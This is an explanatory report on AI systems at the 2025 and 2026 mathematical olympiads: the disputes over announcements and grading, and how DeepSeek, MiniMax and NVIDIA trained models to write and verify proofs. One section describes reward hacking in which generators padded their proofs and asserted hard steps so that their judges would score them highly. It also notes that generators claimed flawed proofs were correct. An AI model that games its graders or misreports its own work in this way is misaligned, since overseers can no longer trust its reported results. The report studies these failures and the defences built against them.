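The best evidence that OpenAI's training had not produced a narrow specialist in olympiad proofs comes from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Brown wrote in August 2025 that OpenAI had used its IMO model, unchanged, in its system for that contest. The system combined answers from several models and reached a gold-level score, and the IMO model was the best of them. This is OpenAI's own account, and programming contests reward some of the same skills as mathematical ones.

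Google DeepMind's evidence is less direct. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports a gold-level score in a contest for university teams. *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) reports that Gemini solved one problem that no team solved. Both pages describe the model as an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that built on the IMO work, but it is unclear how much the developers had changed.

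OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a newer internal model's attempts at all ten research-level problems that mathematicians had set as a test for AI. OpenAI believed that at least five of the proofs were probably correct. It had also thought a sixth was likely correct, but withdrew that claim after outside experts examined the proof. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry, asked for clearer arguments and picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI again calls the 2025 system a "general-purpose reasoning model" but gives no further detail about how it worked.

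The general methods were clearly faster and more convenient, since OpenAI's and Google's models needed no translators and finished in hours instead of days, but they solved no problem that the Lean systems failed to solve. The Lean systems were also partly general, because both started from large language models and, as the *Aristotle* paper notes, both used informal reasoning to break problems into lemmas. Aristotle also trained on many areas of formal mathematics beyond contest problems. When an interviewer asked whether informal reasoning could now match or surpass formal verification, Brown said this was the wrong conclusion. He expected general models to work best combined with tools such as Lean.

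### Proofs that need no marker

The main advantage of a Lean prover is the certainty of its output. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* stresses that Aristotle's proofs did not need human checking. A person had to read only the formal statements, not thousands of lines of proof.

Checking proofs by computer saves a lot of work. At OpenAI, three former medallists read each of the model's proofs. Brown, who studied mathematics at university, and Hsu both said that the proofs were beyond their ability to grade. The *Aristotle* paper argues that checking a complicated proof in prose can be almost as hard as writing it.

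In Asher's thread, Alex Meiburg wrote that some people praised the peculiar style of OpenAI's proofs as efficient and unambiguous, while others found it so confusing that they would take marks off a student for it. He preferred it to proofs that hide an invalid step behind phrases such as "by a standard result". He trusts mathematicians to have worked out the details they skip, but he doesn't trust language models to.

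The guarantee matters more outside contests, where no marking scheme exists. During training, Aristotle proved theorems that mathlib lacked. It also worked through several chapters of Terence Tao's Lean textbook on real analysis, found four exercises that were false as written, and gave a counterexample for each.

Huang and Yang argue the opposite, that formal proofs are too long and technical for most mathematicians to read, and that people need readable proofs to criticize and build on a machine's ideas. Seed-Prover's 4,000-line proof of P4 supports their argument. Aristotle's proof of P4 suggests a compromise, since it came with comments in ordinary language that followed the checked steps and no longer contained the draft's mistake.

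## Grading, announcement and conditions of the 2025 claims

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported 35 marks, exactly the gold cutoff, for proofs they published in full. IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI hired its own markers. Nobody outside either company checked how its model had produced the proofs. The companies announced their results two days apart, which started an argument about what the organisers had asked AI developers to do.

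### From the closing ceremony to 28 July

On 28 June, in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, Jiang (2025) invited Lean users to guess how AI would do at the contest. Kevin Buzzard replied that nobody knew who would enter, or who would keep quiet about a poor result, and that he was nervous about chaos in July. Joseph Myers expected developers in a hurry to announce their results while many people who might comment were still busy at the contest or travelling home from Australia.

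| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Companies working with the IMO meet its representatives and, by one account, agree to announce nothing before 28 July |
| 19 July, morning | The IMO's closing-day statement welcomes the companies' tests, with a caveat from its president |
| 19 July, about 6 pm in Queensland | OpenAI announces its score, after the closing ceremony and before the closing party |
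| 21 July (22 July in Australia) | Google DeepMind announces its score with the IMO's permission |
| 28 July | The date the IMO had asked the cooperating companies to respect |

According to a Reuters report in GDN Online, 2025 was the first year the IMO worked officially with AI developers. Its judges certified the cooperating companies' results and asked them to publish on 28 July. IMO president Gregor Dolinar told Reuters that the contest then allowed them to publish on 21 July. The report gives no reason for the change, but OpenAI's announcement had probably made the original date pointless.

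### What the organisers had asked for

Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that the company spoke with an IMO board member before sharing its result. The board member asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, and it did. In a statement that Willison quotes, Brown adds that nobody asked for a later date. Brown was the only person at OpenAI who spoke to anyone at the IMO, according to *google and openai get 2025 imo gold* (2025), a collection of statements from that week with commentary.

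Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described a broader request, writing that the IMO Board had originally asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the official results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. Mikhail Samin, who criticised OpenAI publicly, gave the most specific account, claiming that the cooperating companies had met IMO representatives in person on 16 July and agreed to announce their results on 28 July or later.

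These accounts are mostly compatible. OpenAI had declined an invitation to the Lean version of the contest about two months earlier, and Brown says the IMO never offered it a version in prose, so it was not one of the companies that agreed to the later date. Samin quotes an unnamed person involved who thought OpenAI could have joined the meeting if it had contacted the IMO in advance, and had in effect chosen not to learn the ground rules. The accounts conflict only over Hassabis's use of "all". If the Board did mean every lab, its request apparently never reached Brown in that form.

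Two rumors from that weekend were wrong. According to a post quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI made its announcement before the closing ceremony, but several people at the contest said it came afterward. The other rumor was that Google's publicity department had caused its delay. Willison, who had repeated it, later corrected his post.

Many of the people running the contest thought OpenAI had behaved badly, whatever the board member had told it. At the closing party, Myers spoke to the IMO's Secretary General, Ria van Huffel, who was happy for him to say that the Jury and coordinators generally felt that announcing so close to the contest was rude and took attention from the contestants. The coordinators generally thought developers should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. Myers said he was not speaking for the Board, and he did not claim that anyone had told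 OpenAI to wait a week. Google had permission for its announcement, but it was also five days early by the coordinators' standard.

*IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by a volunteer who helped set and mark the problems, reports that OpenAI made its announcement within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At the celebration dinner that followed, employees of another, unnamed AI company brought laptops to the markers and asked them to grade solutions by the company's model on the spot. Press coverage then focused on the machines, according to the post. On the Lean forum, Buzzard called OpenAI's haste "distasteful", and Jason Rute and Justin Asher proposed not discussing the model there until the other developers had published.

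### Three kinds of marking

IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs by the same criteria as student solutions, according to Luong and Lockhart, and Dolinar confirmed the total of 35. According to a note at the foot of Google's announcement, the IMO confirmed that the answers were complete and correct, but its review did not cover the system, the process or the underlying model.

Dolinar made the same distinction in the closing-day statement. He wrote that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used, whether people had been involved, or whether the results could be reproduced. He added that a correct proof is valid whether a student or an AI model produces it. AFP (2025) printed his caveat about methods in the same report as his praise for Google's proofs. The two are consistent because the caveat concerns only how the companies produced the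 proofs.

The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025) presents the caveat as a rebuke to OpenAI. When the newsletter asked about the dispute, the Australian Maths Trust, which hosted the contest, pointed it to Dolinar's statement. But the statement announces an event for "later this morning", so the IMO must have written it hours before OpenAI's post at 6 pm. The caveat follows a passage about companies that had tested models privately at the contest, so it applies to Google's result at least as much as to OpenAI's.

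Some of the contest's markers also objected to the word "official". The blogger called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking one or two coordinators to check a proof is very different from using channels approved by the leaders of problem setting and marking. Another coordinator, who described the laptops at the party, wrote that no formal agreement or regulations governed AI participation, and that an on-the-spot reading leaves out most of the normal marking process. The contest publishes a contestant's score on each problem even if it is zero, while a company can leave a zero unreported. Rules for AI entries came only with the 2026 contest.

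These objections cast little doubt on Google's total, since the IMO's president endorsed it by name. They cast more doubt on the idea that Gemini went through the same process as a student. Neither Google nor the IMO published how many coordinators read each proof, or whether they used the contest's marking schemes. Using different schemes would matter most for partial credit, which depends on their wording, but Gemini's five solutions earned full marks.

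OpenAI's three former medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed unanimously on its score. Myers believed that none of the 91 coordinators in Queensland had taken part. Before the contest, he had written that a proper test of prose proofs needs coordinators who have marked human scripts on the same problems, because the marking schemes are not public. OpenAI's markers did not have the official schemes, and the company was paying them. But anyone could read the proofs, so readers would probably have found a serious gap quickly, though they might have missed a smaller fault. One user of the Lean forum found OpenAI's proofs so unreadable that he thought the score depended on how charitable the marker was. Ernest Davis, who once came sixth in the US olympiad, compared them to an informal talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances, and said Google's could go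 into a textbook with little editing.

The markers' strictness mattered more than usual because both totals were exactly 35. A single lost mark on any of the five proofs would have made the result a silver. Suppose that a stricter marker had a 5% chance of taking a mark off each proof. The chance of losing at least one mark would be

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

The 5% is invented, but it shows how a small doubt about each proof becomes a larger doubt about the medal. It casts much less doubt on the mathematics, since a model with 34 marks would have found nearly the same arguments. One skeptical commenter on OpenAI's announcement was willing to believe that the model had performed at roughly this level, even if fairer judges might have scored it slightly below gold.

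Harmonic and ByteDance had Lean check their proofs, so the results did not depend on a marker's leniency, but this method raises questions about how the problems are stated in Lean. Buzzard noted that a team may privately try several formal versions of a problem until its program makes progress with one. He had emailed the 2025 organisers to suggest an official Lean translation, but had received no reply. Myers warned that it is harder than people had hoped to confirm that a Lean file contains a valid proof of the right statement. He added that AI systems can discover bugs in the proof-checking procedure during training.

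### The conditions side by side

Alexander Wei of OpenAI wrote that the company had tested its model "under the same rules as human contestants". He listed the time limit, the ban on tools and the internet, the use of the official problem statements, and the writing of proofs in prose. Google reported similar conditions. The table compares these conditions with a contestant's.

| Condition | Contestant | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
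|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | The same | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Problem text | Official text; may ask about the wording | Official text | Official text, with general hints on IMO problems |
| Tools | Pen, ruler and compasses | None | None, but access to a collection of solutions |
| Work in parallel | None | Many lines of reasoning, number unpublished | Many lines of reasoning, number unpublished |
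| Choice of the submitted proof | The contestant's | Method unpublished | Method unpublished |
| Help from other people | None | IMO could not check | IMO could not check |
| Energy and cost | A day's food | "Very expensive", no figure | No figure |

Models and contestants had the same time limit, but, as under the Grand Challenge's rules, a developer could do more work in that time by adding machines. Parallel copies of a model may repeat each other's work, so a hundred of them are not equal to one solver with a hundred times as long, but a contestant cannot get even part of that benefit.

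Parallel work also makes it unclear how the rule against teamwork applies, especially to OpenAI's system of several agents. The agents were a team if each one counts as a contestant, but they are closer to parts of a brain if the whole system counts as one. The IMO's *Regulations* don't address this because they are about students.

Neither company said whether its system generated many attempts and selected one to submit, or whether people read the attempts and picked a good one. In June, Myers had proposed that the AI should choose which attempts are marked, with a limit on their total length. There is weak evidence from P6 that OpenAI's system made that decision, since Wei wrote that the model "knew" it had no correct solution, and the company submitted none.

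The prose systems received problems worded much more like the contestants' versions than the Lean provers did. Google's general hints resemble the advice a coach gives before the exam. A student may study thousands of past solutions but cannot take them into the exam, and Google left it unclear whether Gemini's access to its collection of solutions was more like studying them beforehand or using them during the exam. Brown wrote that OpenAI's model did not look up documents during the test.

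Nobody outside the companies can estimate their energy use with any confidence. A person uses about 100 watts, so a contestant uses roughly 0.9 kilowatt-hours over the nine hours of the two papers. One large data-centre graphics processor draws about 700 watts and would use 6.3 kilowatt-hours in that time, and the companies certainly used many. Brown told Reuters that the computing had been very expensive but declined to give an amount. In Asher's forum thread, Shreyas Srinivas argued that no sensible discussion could begin until OpenAI disclosed how much computing and energy it had used and how much back and forth had come before the final proofs.

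### Tao's argument about formats

Terence Tao published the best-known criticism of such comparisons on the social network Mastodon. Tao warned against treating AI's capability as a single quantity, with each task either within reach or not. In his view, what a tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help it gets and with how people report the results. He then imagined a team leader who changes the format of the IMO for six students. The changes have counterparts in AI tests:

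1. The students get several days for each problem, or sit in a machine that speeds up time for them. AlphaProof took up to three days on one problem in 2024.
2. The leader rewrites the problems in a form that suits the students. People translated the problems into Lean for Harmonic and ByteDance.
3. The students may use calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks or the internet. A Lean prover depends on a proof assistant.
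4. All six students work on one problem together and tell each other about dead ends. OpenAI's agents may have done something similar.
5. The leader suggests promising approaches and steps in when a student is wasting time. Huang and Yang gave hints of this kind in their first solutions to P1 and P2.
6. Each student writes a solution, and the leader submits only the best. MathArena submitted one of 32 proofs, although the model made the choice.
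7. If no solution is satisfactory, the team withdraws and nobody learns that it took part.

Tao concluded that students who might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some altered conditions. He therefore advised against simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and contestants, unless someone other than the competing teams had set the test method. He also declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the developer had not disclosed before the contest. He later added that his remarks were not about any single result.

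The sixth change is the easiest to test with numbers. Take a student who has an even chance of solving each of the first five problems and no chance on P6, and assume that every problem earns either 7 marks or 0. With the 2025 cutoffs, bronze needs three solutions and gold needs five. On a normal paper, the student gets at least a bronze half the time, and the chance of gold is

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03.

Now let six such students work separately, and let the leader submit a correct solution whenever one exists. The chance that at least one of them solves a given problem is 1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.984, so the chance of solving all five is

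0.984⁵ ≈ 0.92.

Selecting the best of six attempts turns a borderline bronze medallist into an almost certain gold medallist, although none of the students has become better at mathematics.

This result depends on the leader never making a mistake. If the leader instead recognises 90% of correct solutions but also accepts 20% of wrong ones, and submits one of the accepted solutions at random, the chance of a correct submission falls to about 0.81 per problem, and the chance of gold to 0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35. If the leader can't judge at all, the chance of gold falls back to 0.03. The gain therefore comes from the leader's judgement as much as from the extra attempts, so it matters who does the judging. When a system chooses its own proof, recognising a good proof is part of its ability, but when people choose, they supply a skill that the system may lack.

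The example also works only if the students can sometimes solve the problems. If a student has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving each problem, six attempts raise that chance to about 0.6%, and gold remains practically impossible. OpenAI's result on P6 fits this, since a lot of computing still produced no solution.

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, made a shorter version of the same argument in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. She wrote that AI models often generate several solutions and grade them to find the strongest, and that human contestants would probably also score higher if they could do that. Neither OpenAI nor Google has confirmed or denied that its system worked this way, so it is unclear how far the objection applies to them.

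Selecting the best attempts distorts the reported price of a result as well as its score. In a later post, Tao gave the example of a tool that spends $1,000 on each attempt at a problem and succeeds 20% of the time, so a solution costs $5,000 on average. Cline, a company that makes coding software, disclosed in *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026) that it ran several attempts per model, kept the best score on each problem and gave the price of the best run only. The headline price therefore leaves out the failed attempts.

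The seventh change, withdrawing without a trace, is impossible to rule out for 2025. In its closing-day statement, the IMO mentioned a selection of companies but did not name them. Patrick Massot had written on the Lean forum in June that the AlphaProof team claimed to have no interest in competing that year, because a gold would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. He thought this might be a bluff. Google gave no score for AlphaProof in its July announcement.

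### Computing power and the human brain

The companies' main defence is that they kept to the IMO's limits for students. The IMO does not restrict how much a contestant thinks in 4.5 hours, and some contestants think much faster than others.

*google and openai get 2025 imo gold* accepts Tao's objections as valid but argues that they matter mainly for comparing AI models with each other. It considers running many processes at once fair because a person also uses many neurons at once, and because an AI can run many processes in practical work too. It also argues that almost any ordinary student would still score zero with nearly all of Tao's changes in place, except proof assistants, internet searches and very strong hints. That is a guess, but it agrees with the example above, in which selection hardly helps a student whose chances are tiny. Nat McAleese estimated that some 20 of the roughly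 17 million US teenagers in the last four years of school perform at gold level, or about one in a million.

Setting a fair computing limit would also be difficult, because processors and brains have no common unit of work. Energy could be the measure, but the 0.9 kilowatt-hours a contestant uses would run a single large processor for only about an hour and a quarter. A limit that low would exclude almost every serious system and reveal little about reasoning. A spending limit would allow more computing as prices fell, and a limit on the number of submissions would not restrict the computing used to produce each one.

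These replies are convincing against the claim that the scores meant nothing. Two models produced correct prose proofs of five new olympiad problems, and using more processors does not make a correct proof wrong. The replies are less convincing as a defence of Wei's phrase about the same rules. His list leaves out the rule that contestants work alone, and Tao's example of a machine that speeds up time already answers the point about the clock. The difficulty of setting a limit on computing also doesn't justify keeping the amount secret. Published details of the computing, attempts and selection would have let readers judge the comparison.

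The missing figures matter most when comparing AI systems. OpenAI and Google both scored 35, but one may have used many times more computing power than the other. The change from 28 marks in 2024 to 35 in 2025 is also hard to interpret. *IMO 2025*, written by a marker, points out that the exam's content varies so much from year to year that a precise comparison is practically impossible.

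## Training language models to write and check proofs

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has explained in detail how it trained its 2025 model to write proofs. The Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax and the chip maker NVIDIA have since published their methods. All three use language models to judge proofs, both to supply rewards during training and to choose among candidate proofs afterwards. Official markers gave NVIDIA's system 30 marks at the 2026 IMO.

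### Why final answers are not enough

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) reports that rewarding correct final answers raised language models' scores on contests such as the AIME from poor to near-perfect within a year. But this training also reinforces wrong arguments that happen to reach the right answer, and it doesn't work for problems that ask only for a proof.

When a proof is written in prose, another model has to read it and assign the reward, so the prover learns from that model's mistakes as well as its correct judgments.

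### DeepSeek's generator, verifier and meta-verifier

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, an olympiad website. One of DeepSeek's existing models wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

These scores served to train the verifier, which reads a problem and a proof without seeing a reference solution, lists the faults and gives a score. If *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ the verifier's, the reward is

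1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

A verifier that gives 1 to a proof the expert scored 0.5 therefore earns 0.5.

This formula rewards the verifier for its score but not for the faults it lists. A verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0, cite an error that isn't there, and still earn the full reward. Such a report would not help a prover repair the proof. DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults in a report exist and justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward from the formula by the meta-verifier's mark. The average quality of the reports, as judged by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and the verifier's scores stayed just as accurate. Part of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write reports that satisfy the meta-verifier.

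The generator writes the proofs, and it must follow each one with an evaluation of its own work in the verifier's format. Its reward is

*R* = 0.76 · *R*(proof) + 0.24 · *R*(self-evaluation).

The first term is the verifier's score for the proof. The second is the accuracy of the generator's own score, by the same formula as above, multiplied by a meta-verification mark for the written evaluation. If that mark is 1, the possible rewards include these:

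| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator gets some reward for reporting that its proof has failed, but none for falsely claiming success. It gets the most by finding and fixing its errors before it answers. DeepSeek added the second term of the reward because the generator, when asked to write and evaluate a proof in a single response, tended to declare it correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The public models tested on the 2025 USAMO also tended to declare flawed proofs correct.

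As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and people took longer to mark its proofs, so DeepSeek automated the marking too. The verifier reads each proof several times, and the meta-verifier votes on whether each reported fault is real. If enough valid reports agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If the meta-verifier confirms no faults, the proof scores 1. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to a person. This process replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training, and DeepSeek reports that the automated scores agreed well with expert judgment.

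The process depends on repeated reading, which catches gaps that the verifier notices only occasionally. But if training has taught the verifier to accept a faulty step as valid, it misses the error on every reading.

### A search over a pool of proofs

After training, a single model performs all these roles. On the hardest problems, DeepSeek runs it in a loop:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and evaluates each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 evaluations.
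2. The system picks the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight evaluations, preferably ones that found faults.
3. For each pair, the model writes a revised proof. This gives 512 new proofs, which join the pool.
4. The loop ends when a proof passes all 64 of its evaluations, or after 16 rounds.

This resembles Huang and Yang's pipeline on a much larger scale, with a model trained for every step. DeepSeek's model solved P1 to P5 of the 2025 IMO, for 35 marks, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. It was the first open-weight model to reach a gold-level score on an IMO paper. DeepSeek arranged the marking itself, and the solutions to both contests had been public for months, so these results are weaker evidence than official scores. On the problems it failed to solve, the model could usually identify the real faults in its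 proofs.

### How a generator learns to fool its verifier

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more common, whether or not the reward was deserved. Every verifier sometimes gives a high score to a bad proof. If bad proofs of a certain kind often get high scores, the generator will write more of them, because asserting a hard step is easier than proving it. Researchers call this reward hacking.

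MiniMax watched it happen while training its M2 models, when a single language model marked each proof against a marking scheme. The scores rose for several hundred training steps. MiniMax's *MaxProof*, a blog post, compares them with the scores of an independent judge. The share of proofs that got at least 0.7 out of 1 in training but at most 0.3 from the independent judge rose from about 2.9% to 8.0%. Over the same period:

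- The average proof grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters. A long text is more likely to mention the items in a marking scheme, and its gaps are harder to find.
- Proofs that began "We are given" rose from about 10% to 90%, and headings such as "Verification" became standard.
- At the hardest points, phrases such as "it can be shown" took the place of arguments.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *MaxProof*, their technical paper on the same project, that the generator had adapted to its one judge, including the "phrasings it rewarded, errors it was lenient about". They consider this the most harmful pattern, because scores can rise a lot while the proofs stay the same or get worse.

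For the next generation, M3, MiniMax calculated the reward for each proof in four steps. First, simple rules gave zero to empty, repetitive or overlong answers. A language model then removed stock openings and headings so that formatting couldn't earn marks. Next, three judges scored the proof out of 7, two with a marking scheme and one without. The lowest of the three scores became the reward.

This rule undervalues some good proofs. MiniMax accepts this because an undervalued proof is usually one lost attempt among many, while an overvalued one becomes an example for the generator to copy. Its main advice is to keep false positives low, even if that lowers average accuracy.

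Training can also exaggerate small differences between scores. It compares several attempts at the same problem by subtracting the group's average score from each score and dividing by the standard deviation. If the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 7, the best attempt gets a value of about 1.73. It gets the same value if the scores are 3, 3, 3 and 3.1, although a difference of 0.1 is probably noise. MiniMax therefore ignores groups whose scores are nearly equal.

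As a defence, DeepSeek kept retraining its verifier on the generator's newest proofs. MiniMax thought its own models were too weak to judge proofs reliably, so it used outside frontier models. It then reused those models' reports to teach M3 to find errors and repair flawed proofs.

### A smaller search and a smaller model

MaxProof, the search that MiniMax runs with the finished model, is much smaller than DeepSeek's. M3 writes 32 proofs, evaluates each four times and keeps the lowest score. In each of up to ten rounds, it revises four promising proofs twice, once by patching the listed faults and once by looking for a different route. The search stops early only when two proofs have full marks, because the verifier could wrongly give full marks to one. A knockout tournament among the top four proofs then decides which one to submit.

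MiniMax reports 35 marks on the 2025 IMO and 36 on the 2026 USAMO, after removing both contests from the training data. The instructions to the verifier mattered a great deal. They tell it to separate what a proof contains from what the verifier has worked out itself, since otherwise it may supply a missing step and pass an incomplete proof.

A model much smaller than DeepSeek's, which has 671 billion parameters, can do well on olympiad problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters that also scored 35 on the 2025 IMO. It learned to write and check proofs mainly by imitating about 816,000 examples from a larger DeepSeek model. On the 30 harder proof problems in Google DeepMind's IMO-ProofBench, it scored 40.7% after one round of search and 53.4% after five. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 57.7% with the same automatic grader.

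One of the paper's authors, a 2015 IMO gold medallist, marked the IMO proofs except P2, which a language model marked because the proof's long coordinate calculation was hard for a person to check. The total is exactly the gold cutoff, so the medal depends on the seven marks the language model gave P2.

### How NVIDIA trained its 2026 entry

NVIDIA officially entered the 2026 contest with a much larger model, the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* gives a full account of the training, the search and the cost. The system used the general release of the model and two versions trained further, one by imitation (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and one by reinforcement learning (RL).

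For the SFT version, NVIDIA selected 15,879 hard proof problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer DeepSeek model, wrote the proofs and revised the failed ones up to three times. After filtering, 414,890 examples remained:

| Type of example | Number |
|---|---|
| Writing a proof | 58,543 |
| Revising a proof | 67,971 |
| Verifying a proof | 236,360 |
| Checking a verifier's report or a self-evaluation | 52,016 |

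More than half the examples teach the model to judge proofs. NVIDIA kept only some of the reports that gave a score of 0, so that bad proofs would not dominate the set.

The RL version was trained on 9,597 problems that Nemotron had solved in one, two or three out of four attempts. Problems that Nemotron always or never solves would provide little contrast between attempts to learn from. The reward followed DeepSeek's design but depended only on the proof, not on the self-evaluation.

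### From 384 attempts to one submission

At the contest, the system received the official text and had no Lean, other tools or internet access. It worked on each problem in four stages:

1. Each of the three versions writes 128 proofs, 16 from each of eight prompts. The prompts suggest different strategies, such as proving small lemmas first or searching for counterexamples. This gives 384 attempts.
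2. The RL and SFT versions evaluate every proof eight times each, on DeepSeek's scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments are 1.
3. If it accepts none, it takes up to 16 of the best proofs and attaches up to eight critiques to each. All three versions write four revisions of each proof, which gives up to 192 new attempts. The search lasts at most eight rounds, including the first.
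4. Up to three finalists remain, one from each version. Every version marks each finalist 16 times on the IMO's scale from 0 to 7. The proof with the highest average over these 48 marks is the submission, and a tie goes to the shorter proof.

The table shows what each problem cost. One GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor, in this case NVIDIA's GB200.

| Problem | Official marks | Round of the submitted proof | GPU-hours until that proof | GPU-hours in total |
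|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 7 | 1 | 12 | 459 |
| P2 | 7 | 2 | 479 | 670 |
| P3 | 1 | 1 | 241 | 1,388 |
| P4 | 7 | 1 | 43 | 487 |
| P5 | 7 | 1 | 77 | 534 |
| P6 | 1 | 2 | 613 | 1,246 |
| Total | 30 | | 1,464 | 4,785 |

The system generated about 2.3 billion tokens and used 4,785 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 530 GPUs running continuously for the nine hours of the contest. P3 and P6 took 55% of that computing and earned two marks between them, but losing both marks would have put the total below the cutoff of 29. The four complete proofs were ready within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions, and the other two submissions within 100 minutes. The system did not improve on any of them in the remaining time.

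### Which parts of the system mattered

NVIDIA tested its design on 30 problems, 20 of them written for the test. Three models from other companies, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, graded the chosen proofs out of a maximum of 210 points. Used alone, the general release scored 162, the SFT version 165 and the RL version 180. The full system scored 188, but it also used more computation.

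A second test compared ways to use the computing power in the first round. Its scores are lower because it left out the later rounds of revision.

| First-round attempts per problem | Tokens (billions) | Problems with an accepted proof | Jury score out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 by RL | 0.76 | 13 | 135 |
| 256 by RL | 1.59 | 14 | 139 |
| 128 by RL, 64 by SFT | 1.55 | 15 | 159 |
| 128 by RL, 128 by SFT | 2.36 | 18 | 159 |
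| 128 by each of the three versions | 2.67 | 18 | 158 |

Doubling the number of attempts by the same version added four marks. Using a second version instead, for about the same number of tokens, added 24 marks because it solved different problems.

NVIDIA also tested its strict acceptance rule on 300 proofs from a run of the full system, chosen to include many difficult cases. In this test, a proof counted as correct if the jury gave it a 7.

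| Evaluators | Required perfect scores | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| SFT | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| RL and SFT | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| RL and SFT | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| RL and SFT | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The system rejects 81% of the correct proofs, but this does less harm than accepting wrong ones. Accepting a wrong proof ends the search, while a rejected correct proof keeps its high average score, so the system will probably revise it and may still submit it. Allowing two dissenting judgments would have let in about equal numbers of additional wrong and correct proofs.

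Several more sophisticated methods did not improve results. On 51 problems left unsolved after the first round, giving the model a summary of lessons from all earlier proofs produced 42 accepted solutions, while the plain method produced 44. Combining four different proofs into one solved 22 of 47 problems, the same number as revising a single proof.

NVIDIA also tried a quick filter that used three judgments per proof instead of 64 to decide which proofs to revise. On 44% of the problems tested, the filter discarded the first-round attempt that the standard system had later developed into an accepted proof. Human reviewers checked 14 of those accepted proofs and found 13 fully correct. The other was for a problem with a faulty statement.

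### Proofs that every model overrated

At the end of the contest, the verifiers' average scores added up to about 32 marks on the IMO's scale. NVIDIA later had the jury mark the best proofs, and the total was again about 32. The official total was 30. The entire difference came from P3 and P6, where each set of models gave about four marks in total and the official markers gave two.

The unanimity rule did prevent a worse mistake. The searches for P3 and P6 continued until the deadline, which implies that none of their proofs passed all 16 judgments. The conversion may also explain part of the verifiers' error, since it turns a score of 0.5 into 3.5 marks, more than markers traditionally give an incomplete solution. But the jury used the IMO's scale and took the lowest of its three marks, and its marks were still too high. NVIDIA concludes that the models share a blind spot.

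Two marks on two proofs are a small sample, but one of the 300 test proofs shows the same weakness more clearly. It relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold, and a counterexample disproves its final answer. Each of the three versions of Nemotron judged the proof eight times and gave it a perfect score every time, while the jury gave it 0. Models from other companies caught the error, which more judgments from the Nemotron models would probably have missed.

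Other companies' models also overrated attempts at P3 and P6, which casts some doubt on the test results. The jury decided which of the 300 proofs were correct, so if it overrates attempts at the hardest problems, the true share of wrong proofs accepted could be higher than 1.1%. The 13 correct proofs from the human review suggest that such errors are uncommon on problems the system can solve.

The verifier's scores were still useful for ranking. NVIDIA let the search for P6 run past the deadline, and after 8 hours and 25 minutes it produced a proof that the verifier rated above the submitted one. Independent mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, gave it 4 out of 7, which would have raised the total to 33. Extra time did not improve the result on P3.

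## AI entries at the 2026 contest

Contestants sat the two papers of the 2026 IMO in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts International Mathematical Olympiad* (2026). On 22 July, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced that its AI system had scored 42 out of 42. Other testers have since reported full marks for several more systems, but with different markers and test conditions. In some of their tests, the same model scored very differently depending on the software around it.

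### What the organisers required

*AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), an AFP report in the Straits Times, gives the best public account of the rules, which comes from Xiaohongshu, the company that runs the social network RedNote. According to Xiaohongshu, companies received the problems only after the contestants had taken the exam, and they had to submit solutions within a time limit. The rules banned human intervention during the test, and the IMO's organisers graded the proofs.

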